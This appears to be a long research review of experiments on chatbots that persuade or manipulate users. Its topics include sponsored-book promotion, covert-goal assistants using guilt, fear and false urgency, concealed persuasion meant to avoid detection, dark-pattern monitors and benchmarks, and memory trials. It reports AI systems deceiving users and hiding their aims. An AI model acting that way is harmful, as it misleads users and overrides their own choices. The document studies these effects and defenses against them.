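| Praise, such as superlatives and emotional language | 96 pp more often for sponsored books | −8.0 pp (−22.4 to 6.5) |

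Hedging about the alternatives and giving too little detail about them predicted choices better than praising the sponsored book. This doesn't show that praise is ineffective, because with ordinary persuasion the chatbots praised almost every sponsored book, leaving few conversations without praise to compare.

The results for hedging are also only correlations, because the chatbots decided when to hedge. If a reader asks for a short thriller, and the sponsored book is one while the other four are long sagas, the chatbot has good reason to warn her about the sagas' length, but she would probably have chosen the thriller anyway. To test whether hedging itself changes choices, researchers would have to assign caveats to descriptions at random. When the researchers added measures of language such as word count to the analysis, no single tactic remained significant after correction. Human coders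 agreed least often on which descriptions were minimal, so the estimate for minimal descriptions is less certain than the others.

Outright falsehoods were rare. Claims that contradicted the catalogue, such as an inflated rating, appeared only 3 points more often for sponsored books. Plausible claims about a book's reception that the catalogue could not confirm appeared 43 points more often, so a fact-checker would have missed most of the persuasion.

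When told to avoid suspicion, the chatbots described sponsored and other books more evenly. Sponsored books got 67 more words than the others under ordinary persuasion but 29 more under these instructions, partly because the chatbots were also told to keep descriptions similar in length. Minimal descriptions of the other books almost disappeared, with the difference falling from 42 points to 8. Hedging declined less, from 55 points to 38, perhaps because a caveat can pass for honest advice.

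### What the detection scores measure

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then ticked the books they thought the chatbot or search page had favoured. Their detection score was the percentage of ticked books that were sponsored. Participants who had noticed no bias scored zero.

The average score is the share of people who noticed bias multiplied by those people's average accuracy. With ordinary persuasion, 22.3% noticed bias and their accuracy averaged 80.1%, giving a score of 17.9%. Most of the low scores therefore came from people who noticed nothing, while those who did notice bias could usually identify the right book. With search placement, the few who reported bias were right only 24.4% of the time, little better than guessing.

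The score ignores sponsored books that a person failed to tick, so someone who saw four and correctly ticked one would score 100%. No group used a shop without promotion, so we don't know how many people would report bias when there was none.

The low score with disclosure is harder to interpret. About 60% of people in that group said they had noticed no bias, even though they had read a warning and been shown labels. The survey didn't ask whether people had seen the labels. Some may have overlooked them, and others may have reasonably decided that an openly labelled advertisement was not bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the labels but didn't take them into account when judging the chatbot's advice.

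The label and warning didn't clearly protect people either. The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower than with ordinary persuasion, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. A fall of 15.2 points would have removed about 44% of the 34.4 points that persuasion added. This comparison is slightly weaker than the ones above because the researchers ran the disclosure and hidden versions two weeks after the other three. The chatbot used almost the same tactics when the label was present, and occasionally described sponsorship as a sign of quality.

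Hiding the persuasion made it less effective and harder to detect. Hidden persuasion still added 13.8 points over chat placement, about 40% of the effect of ordinary persuasion. The share of people who noticed bias under hidden persuasion did not differ significantly from the share under chat placement. A shop that feared complaints might accept the smaller effect because fewer customers would notice the persuasion.

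### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

A customer who is steered to a different book may like it just as much. To measure how much participants valued their choices, Salvi and colleagues offered each of them a dollar in place of the book. In a pilot, almost everyone had taken the money when the offer was $2. The researchers then explained the experiment, told participants which books were sponsored, and made the offer again.

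| Version | Kept the book before the explanation | Kept it afterwards | Change, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 pp |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 pp |
| Persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 pp |
| Persuasion with disclosure | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 pp |
| Hidden persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 pp |

Before the explanation, the versions did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction, because people would readily have given up books they didn't want. The result counts against the idea that persuasion left people with books they valued much less, but the estimate is imprecise. Compared with search placement, ordinary persuasion could have lowered the share keeping their book by 4.7 points or raised it by 13.8.

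The test is also a weak measure of harm. It shows only whether a person values the book at more than a dollar, so someone steered away from a book she valued at $6 and towards one she valued at $2 would keep the second book and appear unharmed. About two-thirds of people preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, which suggests that most cared little about the books. Because the chatbot had just praised the book, responses to the first offer also partly reflected its persuasion. To learn whether people had chosen well, researchers would need to ask them after they had read the book.

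The second offer reduces that problem because people now knew what the chatbot had been doing. With ordinary persuasion, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book exchanged it for the dollar, while 5 switched from the dollar to the book. Those 26 may have realised that they didn't want the book or been annoyed at the deception. Annoyance probably explains some of the change, because the share of people choosing the book also fell with chat placement, where the chatbot hadn't tried to persuade them. The share fell by 5 points with disclosure too, although those participants already knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books.

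The design left little room for a bad outcome, because the sponsored book came from the same five search results as its rivals and participants paid nothing for it. A shop that promoted an unsuitable pension or an overpriced laptop could do far more damage with the same 34-point effect. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm, and the dollar test concerns only outcome harm. The hidden versions involved process harm because the chatbot concealed its aim, whether or not anyone regretted the book.

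After collecting the data, the researchers found that they couldn't deliver the e-books, so they paid each person who had kept one its retail price instead. That didn't affect the choices, because everyone had expected a real book when choosing. A more serious limitation is that people were choosing a gift, and might have looked harder at the alternatives if they had been spending their own money. But a real advertiser would promote books to the readers most likely to want them, which could make persuasion more effective than it was with random sponsorship. The experiment also covered only one kind of product and one session, whereas Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had users judge a covertly persuading assistant over eight weeks.

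### Warnings during a conversation

If most people miss the promotion, software might spot it for them. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a separate model detects a dark pattern, a design or tactic that steers users against their own interests. They tested it on 150 Americans, who each planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o.

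The researchers scripted the chatbot to use five tactics in each task. It flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed human memories or sensations, slipped in a topic the user hadn't asked about, and encouraged something harmful, such as sharing client names. After each tactic, the user could accept or reject a suggestion. In one case, the chatbot warmly described a hotel that had lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative.

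Participants could flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern. This let the researchers measure whether people recognised a tactic separately from whether they resisted it. Each group had 30 people.

| Help that people received | Tactics they flagged | Steered suggestions they followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| A briefing on the five tactics beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
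| The briefing and an exercise in writing a manipulative message | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warnings during the chat that they could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warnings during the chat that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warnings significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot, by 18 points. In that group, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of people who had no help. Yet people who got these warnings didn't flag significantly more tactics or report greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. Across the whole experiment, 80% of people flagged no tactics.

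Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising persuasion and resisting it may be distinct. Someone who recognises a sales pitch can still want the product because it looks good. Participants flagged claims of human experience more often than any other tactic (14.0%) but still followed 73.3% of the suggestions that came with them. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which people who correctly recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the promoted option.

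The evidence that people can resist a tactic without recognising it is weaker, because flagging is a poor measure of recognition once people have been warned. Someone who has just read a warning about flattery may see no point in flagging the same message. The warnings also named the suspected tactic, so these people had been told about it, whatever they later reported.

The experiment also doesn't show that warnings made people better judges of advice. On average, the dog barked at about four messages per person that the script had not marked as manipulative. So many alarms could make people reject suggestions in general, including good ones, and the compliance figures wouldn't reveal this because they cover only suggestions that came with a tactic. The researchers also counted unanswered choices as rejections, and people left 18% of the end-of-task choices unanswered.

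The other forms of help may also work, but with 30 people in a group, only large differences would be clear. The advance briefings lowered compliance by about 12 points, which was not quite significant. Requiring a written reply was not significantly worse than letting people dismiss the warning. The researchers recognise that a monitor also influences people, since it changes what they do while they read another system's answer, and they recommend independent audits of it.

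### One paragraph of AI literacy

A warning before the conversation requires no software to monitor the chat. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning was a single paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then had at least three exchanges with a model that was trying to change their view of housing policy or another political topic.

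The warning reduced the change in people's views by an estimated 48.1% (95% CI 36.8% to 59.5%). The absolute reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale, which is about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change in the control groups. The 48.1% estimate depends on how the researchers combined the results, because they calculated a percentage for each topic before averaging, and the change varied widely between topics.

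The percentage also depends on what counts as persuasion. The model nearly always argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one the second time even without an argument. Some of the change in the control group may therefore not have been persuasion. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups still holds, because Orchinik and Rand assigned the warning at random.

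In the second experiment, telling some participants which side the model would argue for was no more effective than the general warning. Overall trust in AI did not fall significantly, which suggests that the warning did not simply put people off chatbots. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning also made people less willing to accept good advice.

Other warnings have done much less. Pop-ups did not remove the advantage of political ads tailored to personality, and telling people that an autocomplete tool was biased did not stop it from shifting their opinions. The wording may matter, because a "Sponsored" label identifies the promoted book but not the slant in the descriptions of the other four, whereas Orchinik and Rand warned people directly about selective information. The task may matter too, because someone asked about housing policy can rely on her existing view, while a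 shopper who distrusts the chatbot still has to choose between books she knows only from its descriptions. Testing Orchinik and Rand's warning in the bookshop experiment would help to separate these explanations. The results may also conflict less than they seem to, because the range of uncertainty around the label's effect includes a reduction almost as large as the one Orchinik and Rand found.

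### Advertising in ChatGPT in late 2026

ChatGPT now shows ads, in a form quite different from the persuading chatbot. OpenAI began testing them in the US on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* says that by 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of countries at 83 and reports only 20,000 advertisers in late August.

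ChatGPT may show ads to adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, but not on more expensive plans. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads usually appear below a reply, with a label, and OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while users wait for an image. Ads don't appear in temporary chats or near conversations about health or politics. Users on the Free plan can remove them in exchange for lower usage limits and fewer features.

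The system chooses which ad to show based on the current conversation, what the ad offers and the advertiser's bid. If the user has turned on personalised ads and memory, it can also use past chats and saved notes, so the note about crime fiction could lead to an ad for a new thriller. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks. If the user turns personalisation off, the system stops using past chats but still matches ads to the current one. Personalised ads were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

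OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that they run on separate systems, and that ChatGPT can't see an ad unless the user shares it. If so, the ads resemble the placement tested in the bookshop, with a label added, more than the persuasion that led 61.2% of people to a sponsored book. Placement had little effect there even without a label. ChatGPT's answers can still influence which ads appear, because the help page lists its replies among the signals for choosing an ad. A reply that recommends thrillers could therefore lead to an ad for a thriller directly below it.

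Users can't confirm the separation by reading a reply, and their satisfaction is not good evidence of it. OpenAI reported in a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. In the bookshop experiment, people rated their experience with the persuading chatbot 4.16 out of 5, the same as with the chatbot that used the catalogue's descriptions.

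## Experiments that measure tactics, beliefs and actions separately

A chatbot selling the thriller might hint that a real crime fan would be ashamed to miss it. The reader might then decide that it is the best of the three novels and buy it. The tactic, the belief and the purchase can each occur without the others, so a study that records only one of them can't show whether the others occurred. The reader might resent the hint and buy the saga, believe the praise and buy nothing, or buy the thriller after an honest description.

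Akbulut and colleagues recorded models' tactics and people's beliefs and actions in nine experiments. They define a model's propensity as the rate at which it uses manipulative cues, and its efficacy as the change in people's beliefs or actions after talking to it. A manipulative cue is a tactic that raters can identify and count, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency.

Researchers have to observe actions because people often don't recognise what influenced them, as in the bookshop and autocomplete experiments. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that 86% of participants in one study followed Claude's advice, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had influenced their decision. Some who followed the advice would presumably have made the same choice without it, so the 86% doesn't measure steering.

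### Policies, funds and supplements

The nine experiments had 10,101 participants, of whom 3,749 were in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Each person gave an initial view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three groups:

- The control group turned over six flip cards that favoured one side.
- The second group had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of arguing for one side.
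- The third group talked to the same model with a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had two chances to act on it, one of which involved their own bonus money.

| Step | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | Support or oppose a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition | Divide a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one | Choose between a stronger supplement and a safer one |
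| Action without money | Sign a petition | Ask to see a financial adviser | Ask to see a health adviser |
| Action with money | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group | Invest part of an extra bonus in the chosen funds | Give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, but told participants so only at the end.

People who started on the opposite side from the cards or the model counted as switching views if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who started neutral or on the same side counted as becoming more certain if they moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

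### What changed, and by how much

Akbulut and colleagues report most results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In the finance experiments, 327 people switched to the fund promoted by the model with manipulative instructions and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. In the control group, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44, where 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

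The model raised the share of people who switched from 35% to 65%, an increase of 30 percentage points. The rate not quite doubled, so the ratio of 3.44 doesn't mean that 3.44 times as many people switched.

The table compares each version of the model with the cards. A dagger (†) marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Model's instructions | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
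| Switched sides | Covert goal and cues | 2.10† | 3.44† | 1.42† |
| Switched sides | Covert goal only | 1.83† | 3.05† | 0.79 |
| Became more certain | Covert goal and cues | 1.46† | 4.76† | 1.04 |
| Became more certain | Covert goal only | 1.39† | 3.53† | 0.73† |
| Action without money | Covert goal and cues | 1.34† | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Action without money | Covert goal only | 1.25† | 1.16 | 1.05 |
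| Action with money | Covert goal and cues | 1.25 | 1.52† | 1.16 |
| Action with money | Covert goal only | 1.25 | 1.38† | 1.02 |

In public policy and finance, the model changed views more than actions. On policy, manipulative instructions raised the share of people who switched sides from 31% to 49%, but raised the share who signed a petition only from 34% to 40%. The share who donated rose from 12% to 15%, which was not statistically significant. In finance, the share who invested their bonus rose from 52% to 62%.

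The action measures are hard to interpret. The policy experiments counted signatures on petitions that matched the model's goal, but participants saw only the petition that matched their own final view. Switching sides could therefore raise the count even if the conversation made no one more willing to sign. In finance, people invested in whichever mix of funds they had chosen, so a chatbot that made them more confident in general would also have raised the investment measure.

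The experiments also do not show that anyone chose badly. Each supplement had an advantage over the other, and a cautious investor and a bold one could both have good reasons for their choice of fund.

### The health result and the differences between countries

In health, the model with only a covert goal was less persuasive than the cards on one measure. Half the people who talked to it became more certain of the supplement it promoted, compared with 58% of those who read the cards. People rated its knowledge 2.78 out of 5, compared with 4.06 and 4.32 for the equivalent chatbots in finance and policy. They also found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that built-in safeguards on health topics made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions.

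The cards may also explain part of the result. The health cards looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, whereas the policy cards looked like summaries of search results. The health cards alone led 46% of people to switch. With manipulative instructions, the model got 55% of people to switch in health and about 49% in policy, yet its odds ratio was lower in health because it was compared with more persuasive cards. The paper's ranking of the three subjects, which puts health last, therefore partly reflects differences between the control groups.

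Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed significantly from each other in five of 12. In health and policy, Indian participants were less likely to become more certain of their view but more likely to take both kinds of action.

These comparisons combine all three groups, including the people who only read cards. They show that the populations responded differently to the tasks, but not that the model had a larger or smaller effect in India. The policies, funds and bonuses also differed there. Developers would have good reason to test a model in each country where they sell it, but these figures don't show where people are easiest to manipulate.

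### Counting the cues

The researchers looked for eight cues in the policy conversations:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- blaming or disparaging another group
- casting doubt on people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Gemini used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to use them and in 8.8% when given only a covert goal, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions.

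Manipulative instructions did make people more certain in the other two subjects, finance and health, and in health they also made people more likely to switch. But nobody counted the cues in those conversations, so the cues may not be the reason. The health chatbot with these instructions also got a higher rating for knowledge (3.32 compared with 2.78), so it may have held a better conversation.

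People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on the user's surroundings. No individual cue was significantly associated with actions. Google DeepMind (2026) says that certain tactics may be more likely to produce harmful outcomes, but calls for more research. As with hedging in the bookshop experiment, correlations can't establish this, because the model might have appealed to guilt only when someone was already resisting.

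A language model did the counting, guided by a few labelled examples. Akbulut and colleagues tested this judge on clear cases that at least two outside experts had labelled, and it was right 94.8% of the time. On harder cases, which were replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched human raters only 57.3% of the time.

Experts also reviewed a small number of the hard cases. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. It was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the lay raters. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the judge had learned a more stable idea of manipulation than lay raters have. But 0.15 is still very low, which suggests that even experts and a carefully prompted model disagree about what counts as manipulation.

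The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably real, since the same judge scored both sets of replies. Labelling errors matter more for the correlations, because they tend to hide any link between cues and outcomes. Measurement error could therefore partly explain the lack of a link between cues and actions.

Replacing the participants with simulated users roughly doubled the rates, to 64.5% with manipulative instructions and 22.3% with only a covert goal. When the model had no side to argue and was just helping the simulated user decide, the rate was 1.9%. The simulations ranked the three conditions in a sensible order, but would have overestimated how often people in the experiment encountered these tactics.

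### A hidden goal with and without tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants each considered three imagined decisions. Some were about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others were about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. For each decision, the researchers designed one good option and three poor ones, such as a product that didn't exist or blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking to a neutral assistant, an assistant with a hidden goal of promoting a poor option, or an assistant with that hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics.

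| Assistant | Moved to a poor option, purchases | Moved to a poor option, emotional problems | Called the assistant helpful, purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 97.5% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% | 86.8% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 78.9% |

The purchase figures are uncertain, because the preprint's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden goal. Either way, both manipulative assistants had a large effect, and the list of tactics had no detectable additional effect.

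Supplying a list of tactics could still have made a moderate difference. Each group had only about 39 people, so the margin of error on the comparison between the two manipulative assistants is at least 13 percentage points either way. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of the tactics themselves, because a model given only a hidden goal can use them unprompted, as Gemini did in some of its replies.

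The tactics did make the manipulation easier to spot. Among people who discussed purchases, 28.9% of those using the tactical assistant mentioned signs of hidden motives without being asked about them, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only a hidden goal. Among people who discussed emotional problems, the figures were 9.7% and 8.1%.

Sabour and colleagues classified 45.8% of that assistant's replies in emotional conversations as inducing pleasure and 5.1% as guilt-tripping. The eight cues listed in the Google DeepMind experiments include guilt but not charm or flattery, so a judge using that list could miss much of what this assistant did.

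*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the published version reports that manipulative assistants raised the odds of preferring a poor option by roughly five to eight times. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* says people chose such options "about five to eight times more often", a common misreading of odds. If 28% of people would choose a poor option anyway, multiplying the odds by eight raises the share to about 76%, or 2.7 times as many people.

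All these decisions were hypothetical. The results show that people's preferences moved, but not that anyone would have bought the fitness tracker.

### Changing minds and prompting action

Much of the research on AI persuasion measures whether people's beliefs change, but not whether they then act differently. The UK AI Security Institute's overview of its own studies, *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), reports that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

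*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14,779 UK adults, using real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. A model tried to persuade people to sign without revealing this aim, while a control group talked to a model about an unrelated subject such as recycling. To sign, people had to open a separate website, enter a name and email address and agree to receive updates. The researchers counted only those who finished.

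Persuasion raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave an extra 4.9% of their bonus, or about £0.08, to the organisation behind the petition. The effects on signing are larger than the 5 to 7 points in the Google DeepMind experiments, but the control group there had read one-sided arguments, while the control group here had chatted about recycling and read nothing about the cause.

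The instructions that changed attitudes most differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions, but signing rose by similar amounts (12 and 13 points). The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

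Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the conditions with larger effects on attitudes had larger effects on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

The correlations are very imprecise because there are so few conditions. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The eight strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation to predict. And because the correlations compare sets of instructions rather than individuals, they don't show whether a person who changes her mind is more likely to act.

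Part of the explanation is that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An opinion survey would miss the effect on signatures, because a supporter who signs may hold the same view as before. A survey could also miss the assistant's effect in the thriller example, if the reader already wanted the book and the assistant only got her to buy it that evening.

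The petition experiments are limited because the researchers paid people to take part in the conversations, and because signing a petition takes little effort. Still, their results weaken the inference from the *Levers* experiments that personalisation has little effect on what people do. Personalisation added less than half a point to changes in opinion there, but those experiments didn't measure its effect on actions, which could be larger or smaller.

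### What benchmarks of text can still do

A benchmark that scores only a model's replies measures the model's propensity to use certain tactics, with no person involved. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests 14 models with 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of dark pattern, and uses three language models to judge the replies.

| Pattern | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
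| Fostering a sense of friendship with the user | 77% |
| Producing harmful content on request | 55% |
| Presenting itself as a person | 35% |
| Favouring its developer's products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | 13% |

The average of 48% doesn't measure how often users meet dark patterns, because the prompts were deliberately provocative and the researchers couldn't test the models with the private system prompts that companies use in their products. The models are also old, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the newest. Writing harmful content on request doesn't necessarily steer the user. The judges also had biases, since Gemini was more lenient than the other two about brand bias in Gemini models.

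Such tests are still useful for comparing models, because a developer can cheaply run the same prompts on every new version before releasing it. Favouritism towards the developer's products ranged from 1% of replies for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4, a difference large enough to investigate. Benchmarks can also catch problems that users are unlikely to notice. For example, someone who asks for a summary because she hasn't read the original won't know that the summary has changed its meaning.

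A model can score low on DarkBench and still influence people. The four Claude models tested had the lowest overall rates of dark patterns, between 30% and 36%. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared how much seven newer models changed participants' political views in two experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive. The two results are compatible because the models were from different generations, and a model can persuade people through open argument without using dark patterns.

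## Trials in which people use an assistant for days or weeks

Most of the experiments so far took place in a single sitting. Longer trials can test an assistant's memory as it builds up and show whether an effect grows or fades. They can also show how often an assistant gets a chance to influence someone. Experimenters normally guarantee that chance by choosing the topic.

### Five days of advice about relationships

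Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, compared two kinds of personalisation with none. In this Google DeepMind trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. Each day had its own topic, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot:

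- The control version kept nothing from one day to the next.
- The memory version received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, which the researchers updated after each day.
- The survey version received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long questionnaire about the person's life, hobbies and psychology.

Participants rated the memory and survey versions as more personalised than the control version, by 0.67 and 0.79 SD respectively.

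Most of the changes over the five days occurred in all three groups. People felt closer to the chatbot after each session, with ratings rising about 0.6 points from the first session to the last, but the groups' average scores over the whole trial differed by at most 0.06 points. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness also rose at about the same rate in every group.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute these rises to repeated use, but everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group that went without one for the five days. The changing topics may also have contributed, if those later in the week invited more intimate conversation. The evidence that personalisation made little difference is stronger, because participants were randomly assigned to the different versions. However, the researchers designed the trial to detect effects of about 0.3 SD and could have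 missed smaller ones.

The table shows how the two personalised versions differed from the control version, in points on each rating scale or in the number of suggestions accepted. A dagger (†) marks a difference with a P value below 0.05.

| Outcome | Memory | Survey profile |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot, averaged over the trial | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Regret about sharing information or about decisions | +0.08 | +0.14 |
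| Impossible suggestions accepted | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | +0.48† | +0.28 |
| Advice uptake reported at the first session | −0.34† | −0.39† |

The suggestions come from a test of over-reliance given after the last session. Participants had to propose unusual uses for a household object, and believed that part of their bonus depended on the proposals being plausible. The AI offered ideas, some of which were impossible. Neither kind of personalisation made people significantly more likely to accept the impossible ones.

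People who had used the memory version did accept more of the plausible ideas. Taking a good suggestion isn't over-reliance, but if the effect is real, five days with an assistant that remembered them made people readier to take its ideas on a task that had nothing to do with relationships. The difference may well be due to chance. The comparison was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not registered it as a main test, and they did not adjust it for the many other comparisons they made. Among 20 comparisons with no real effect, one would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05.

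### The first day and the later ones

The lower advice uptake on the first day is hard to explain. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone before they have built any rapport may feel presumptuous. That could explain the result for the survey version. But the researchers point out in a footnote that the memory version's memory was empty on the first day, so it differed from the control version only in having instructions on how to personalise its replies. Those instructions alone may have put people off, in which case the survey version's result may have little to do with the profile either. Jain and colleagues had the same difficulty in their study of sycophancy.

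Uptake then rose in every group. It rose fastest in the group with the survey profile, whose shortfall had roughly halved by the fifth day. Someone who tested these assistants for only one day would have concluded that personalisation makes people less receptive to advice.

Memory may also have led people to reveal more. The three groups described their conversations as equally deep and intimate. But the number of disclosures in what people wrote, such as feelings, opinions and personal experiences, rose by 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group. Averaged over the trial, the counts were 3.04 and 3.34, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. These counts were also exploratory, and they didn't measure how sensitive the disclosures were. If the effect is real, it would reinforce itself, because each new disclosure gives the assistant more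 to remember.

The trial also measured how comfortable people felt seeking advice from chatbots, acquaintances, friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with all three kinds of human adviser fell in the control and memory groups. In the survey group, comfort with friends and experts held steady, although only the result for experts was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels like a machine, while one that recalls the previous day's conversation feels more like a person and so replaces human advisers more easily. This doesn't explain why comfort also fell in the control group, whose chatbot kept no memory from one day to the next.

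After five days, all the groups were more willing to agree that it is acceptable to seek advice, care or friendship from a chatbot. Personalisation did not make people more accepting of chatbots in general. On advice, both personalised groups ended up slightly less approving than the control group.

### Four weeks with and without memory

A longer trial also found that memory had little effect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly chose which participants' chatbots could draw on earlier conversations.

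People noticed whether the chatbot had a memory, rating its memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it had one and 33.0 when it did not. Memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health. It made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend and less like a tool (by 3.0 points out of 100), and made AI seem slightly more conscious (by 4.5 points).

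Kirk and colleagues also varied how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. This had a larger effect, moving ratings 14.5 points towards "friend". Even when the chatbot had no memory, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 13.2 points more personalised. Users may therefore be poor judges of how much an assistant draws on what it knows about them.

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder versions. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging over time and the colder ones more engaging. Ratings from a single conversation, which developers often use in training, would have overstated how much people would like the relationship-seeking versions a month later.

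Both trials count against the idea that memory alone creates strong bonds within a few weeks. They don't show whether an assistant that remembers a reader could sell her the thriller more easily, because the chatbot had nothing to promote in either trial.

### Whether people act on the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults each talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed a hobby or interest. When asked two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

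The first figure doesn't measure steering, and neither does the finding in another study that 86% of people followed Claude's advice, because an assistant that tells people to see a doctor or update a CV may only be agreeing with a plan they already had. Comparing the results with the hobby group's doesn't rule this out, because that group received different advice about different matters. A direct test would randomly give people with the same problem different advice, such as phoning or writing after a quarrel, and compare what they did. All the answers were also self-reported, and some people may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers hoped they had.

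One comparison in the trial isolates the effect of giving the assistant personal information. For some participants, GPT-4o received demographic details, questionnaire answers and a description of their problem before the conversation started. Of these people, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% of those whose chatbot started without this information. The gain of about 4 percentage points is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 8. The information may have made the assistant more influential, or it may have made the advice easier to follow by fitting it to the person's life. Luettgau and colleagues think the gain may be a lower bound for real assistants, which can draw on hundreds of conversations. The trials of memory give little reason to expect a much larger effect, though they measured different things.

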